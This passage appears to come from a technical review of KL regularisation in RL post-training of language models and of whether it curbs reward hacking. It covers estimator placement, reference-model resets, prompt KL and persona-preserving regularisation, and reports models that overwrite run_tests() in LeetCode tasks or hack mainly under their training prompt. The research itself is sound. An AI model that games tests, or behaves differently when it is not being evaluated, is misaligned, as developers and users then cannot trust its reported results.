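The table shows the effect in the example. A positive weight makes a sampled response less likely, and a negative weight makes it more likely. When the exploit's probability is 50%, the average pull on its log-odds is a quarter of the difference between the two weights.

| Version | Weight on the exploit | Weight on the honest solution | Average pull away from the exploit |
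|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.15 (correct) |
| K2 in the loss | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.15 (correct) |
| K3 in the loss | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.49 |
| K3 in the reward | 2.93 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Putting K1 in the loss doesn't restrain the policy on average. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving only noise that averages to zero. A researcher who compared this version with β = 0 would find no difference in hacking and might wrongly conclude that the KL penalty doesn't matter.

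Using K3 in the reward causes a different problem because K3 is never negative, so a response that has become rarer than in the reference model is also penalized. If the response is ten times rarer, K3 is 6.7, and training makes it rarer still, which pushes the policy further from the reference model.

K2 is a poor estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward have the same average gradient if the samples come from the current policy.

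### GRPO's usual version and exploits

GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. If each response counts as a single choice, Tang and Munos show that this version minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi_\theta)$. The best policy is then no longer the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. It becomes

$$\pi^*_{rev}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

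where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, so this version also can't favour a correct answer over an exploit that passes. But it restrains exploits much less on problems where nothing else passes.

The exploit discussed earlier starts at 0.09%. With β = 0.2, the best policy uses it 12% of the time under the correct gradient and 80% of the time with K3 in the loss. For an exploit that starts at one in a billion, with β = 0.1, the figures are 0.002% and 90%. With K3 in the loss, the failing responses keep a share of roughly β, however rare the exploit was at the start. The one-in-a-billion exploit would still have to appear in a sample before training could reinforce it.

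The difference also affects when the exploit begins. The next table shows what fraction of the reward's push towards the 0.09% exploit each version of the penalty cancels at β = 0.02.

| Exploit's current probability | Correct gradient | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 14% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% |
| 99% | 23% | 200% |

K3 in the loss barely counteracts the exploit while it is spreading. Its effect is strong only once almost every response uses the exploit, and even then it is erratic. When 99% of responses use the exploit, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no other response, and in those groups the weight on the exploit is 1.0 instead of the correct 7.0. When another response appears, its weight is about −99 instead of −4.6. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry: the pull levels off for responses the policy has made common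 and can become very large for those it has made rare.

These figures come from a model with one choice per response, but real responses are sequences of tokens. Tang and Munos point out that an early token changes which tokens come later, an effect that penalties added to the loss one token at a time also ignore. If a response commits early to rewriting the tests, the penalty on that decision doesn't include the divergence that follows from it. Putting k1 in the reward and summing it over the response includes that later divergence.

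*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later model from the developer of DeepSeek-R1, corrects K3 by multiplying it by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{old}$ before differentiating. This ratio equals 1 at the first update, but its gradient supplies the missing part. In the example, the pull of 0.49 from the loss and the 0.66 from the reward add up to the correct 1.15. The developers made the change for stability, because large weights on rare tokens had produced noisy updates that degraded the samples. They also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain and mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

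The same recipe uses a separate KL divergence to measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that produced the samples, and it ignores low-scoring responses for which this gap is too large. Like clipping, this limits the use of stale data but does not keep the policy near its starting point.

### Training results for the estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study from Mila, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and other institutions, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

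K3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every value of β. K1 in the loss made training unstable for Qwen at the two highest values and for Llama at every value except 0.1. Where Qwen's training stayed stable, the results resembled those without a penalty, as the theory predicts. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every value.

The other two versions trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science subjects. Raising β lowered accuracy with both versions, including the one with the correct gradient.

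One reason to keep some penalty is that it can stabilise training on responses from an outdated copy of the policy. Large training systems often use such a copy so that processors don't sit idle. In a further experiment with the copy up to ten steps behind, training became unstable without a penalty. Adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss, with β = 0.005, stabilised it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β set to 0.5. Using K1 in the loss gave almost the same results as using no penalty. Using K2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than using K3 did, and the rewards varied less.

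Neither study measured reward hacking. Both used mathematics problems with answer checkers, so they show which versions restrain the policy and train stably, but not which ones delay or limit an exploit. At the same β, K1 in the reward restrains the policy better than K3 in the loss, so it might also slow an exploit more, but confirming this would require a test in a hackable environment.

A paper that gives only the value of β, without saying how the penalty is computed and where it is applied, therefore leaves out details that could change its result. Published descriptions conflict even for ProRL, a prominent recipe. Liu, Liu and colleagues write that ProRL used K2 in the loss, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives it the gradient of K3 in the loss.

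### Resetting the reference model

ProRL's developers also reset the reference model periodically so that the growing penalty would not stall training. In the version that *Scaling Up RL* describes, they restarted the optimizer at each reset too, discarding the running averages it uses to set the size of each update.

Resets make a strong penalty behave like a weaker one. If training reaches the best policy at each stage, $k$ stages act like a single stage with β divided by $k$, as Ackermann and colleagues note. For problems where only the exploit can pass, and with the correct gradient, this gives:

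| | β = 0.2, exploit starts at 0.09% | β = 0.1, exploit starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 12% | 0.002% |
| After the second | 95% | 33% |
| After the third | 99.97% | 99.99% |

A penalty strong enough to suppress either exploit when the reference model is fixed fails to do so after the reference model has been reset twice. Real training stages may end long before the policy reaches its optimum, which would delay the failure. Still, a recipe can keep the penalty throughout training and produce a model far from its starting point.

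Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, see this freedom as the main advantage of resets. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training raises the average reward but shifts probability to other responses, making the best one exponentially rare. A penalty with a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem. A strong penalty can keep the best response from becoming rare, but it also keeps the policy's reward far below the maximum. A penalty weak enough to allow a reward near the maximum has a strong corrective effect only after the best response has nearly disappeared.

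With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage, so the policy improves in small, safe steps and still eventually reaches the highest reward. Huang and colleagues prove this for several algorithms, including simplified versions of GRPO, assuming that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

Their guarantee concerns the proxy reward. They define the best responses as those with the highest reward, which include any exploit that passes every test. Resets might prevent an exploit that earns only partial credit from crowding out full solutions before the model learns to favour those solutions. Faster and more reliable optimisation offers no protection against an exploit that earns full marks.

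Resets also change how the penalty affects an exploit that the model has already learned. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.7% of accepted responses in the original model and 40% at the time of a reset. Resetting the reference model changes the share that the penalty favours from 0.7% to 40%. Li and colleagues note that, in general, a KL penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

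If a model learns a reward hack before its reference model is reset, the hack becomes part of the reference behaviour. The timing in published runs makes this a realistic concern. *DeepSeek-R1* reset its reference model every 400 steps, while Qwen3-4B's hacks on LeetCode outnumbered correct solutions within 100 steps. A similar hack in a run with DeepSeek-R1's schedule would be well established before the first reset.

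If the developers later closed the loophole, the penalty would slow the model's return to solving tasks as intended. Giving up an exploit that the reference model uses 95% of the time adds about 3 nats of divergence. That subtracts 0.6 from the reward at β = 0.2 but only 0.003 at β = 0.001, so the small penalties in most reasoning recipes would barely slow the return. Developers who find a hack could avoid the problem by going back to a reference model from before the hack appeared.

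No one seems to have compared hack rates under fixed and reset reference models in a coding environment. Ackermann and colleagues found that, with learned scorers, resetting the reference model worked better than keeping it fixed in some cases but not in others.

### Penalising drift on the prompt

An ordinary KL penalty covers the whole response. The UK AI Security Institute limited it to the final code to make the visible reasoning more faithful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at ICML 2026, applies no KL penalty to the response.

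A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those in the prompt. The predictions within the prompt normally go unused because its text is already fixed. Prompt KL regularisation compares these predictions with the reference model's and penalises the difference, while leaving the model's responses free to change.

Across three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes, this penalty kept hack rates below 3%, while standard training produced rates as high as 100%. Accuracy on the intended task matched or exceeded that of standard training. The method needed no change to the reward or the environment, so the researchers didn't have to identify the exploit first.

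The researchers ran two further experiments to find the reason. A model computes internal values, called activations, at each token of the prompt and uses them when it writes the response. The researchers tried steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations to discourage a behaviour. Steering at the prompt's tokens combined low hacking with high accuracy better than steering at the response's tokens.

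They also swapped the activations at the prompt's tokens between models, which could transfer hacking to a model or reduce it. Since only the prompt activations came from the donor model, some of the difference between hacking and not hacking must already be present before the response begins. Training may have changed how the model represents the task, for instance from a problem to solve to a test to pass.

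This suggests how a response penalty could miss the relevant change. The penalty measures only the probabilities of response tokens, and the exploit can earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty for changing them. The reward doesn't depend on how well the model predicts the prompt, so a penalty on those predictions competes with it less directly. Because of a similar imbalance, a small penalty can change a model's reasoning but still be too weak to stop the hack.

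The swaps don't prove that hacking can arise only through changes in how the model processes the prompt. A model could learn an exploit that changes only how it generates the response. A response penalty also affects the prompt's activations indirectly, because the same parameters process both. The low hack rates are evidence that exploits confined to the response are hard to learn in those three tasks, but this may not hold for longer training or other exploits.

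Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide related evidence from models they fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the same model before fine-tuning, only at tokens before the response. This reduced the hacking, with the largest effects in the middle layers. In most models, the few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn mattered most. In models that hacked mainly under the system prompt used in training, the system prompt's tokens mattered more.

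### Two penalties on the same loophole

Zhao and colleagues also compared an ordinary response penalty with a new one, persona-preserving regularisation, in the LeetCode environment where a response can overwrite `run_tests()`. They trained Qwen3-4B with a system prompt that described it as a programmer. The new method also has the policy answer without that system prompt, and penalises drift from the original model's behaviour in those answers. It still penalises responses, but not the ones that earn the reward.

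Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. The researchers tested each model under four system prompts, including one that forbade hacking, and the table gives the averages.

| Training method | Accuracy | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
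| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.1% |

This is the clearest case in a coding environment of an ordinary KL penalty preventing hacking. The effect is stronger than the theory predicts, since at β = 0.05 an exploit that starts at 0.09% should still take over problems that the model can't solve. The penalty probably slowed all learning, so the run ended before the exploit could spread. This explanation is supported by accuracy under the ordinary penalty, which never rose more than 3 points above the starting model's. Longer runs would show whether the penalty prevented the hacking or only postponed it.

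Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in the same kind of environment, and reward hacking occurred in all ten of their unmonitored runs on the standard problems. It occurred in none of the runs with a KL coefficient 50 times larger, although other settings may also have differed.

Persona-preserving regularisation prevented the hacking and kept the accuracy gain. The gain is uncertain, because 4 or 5 points is within the reported variation for some of the prompts, but the difference in hack rates is far too large to be explained by such variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging exploits in the default setting also makes them rarer under the training prompt, so the reward reinforces them less often.

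Their fine-tuning experiments show what can happen if the model learns the exploit anyway. When the examples taught Qwen3-4B to hack, a similar penalty cut the hack rate under other system prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. The method also made planted backdoors more specific to their triggers. A model trained this way could rarely hack in ordinary tests but still do so under the training prompt, so developers would need to test it under that prompt too.
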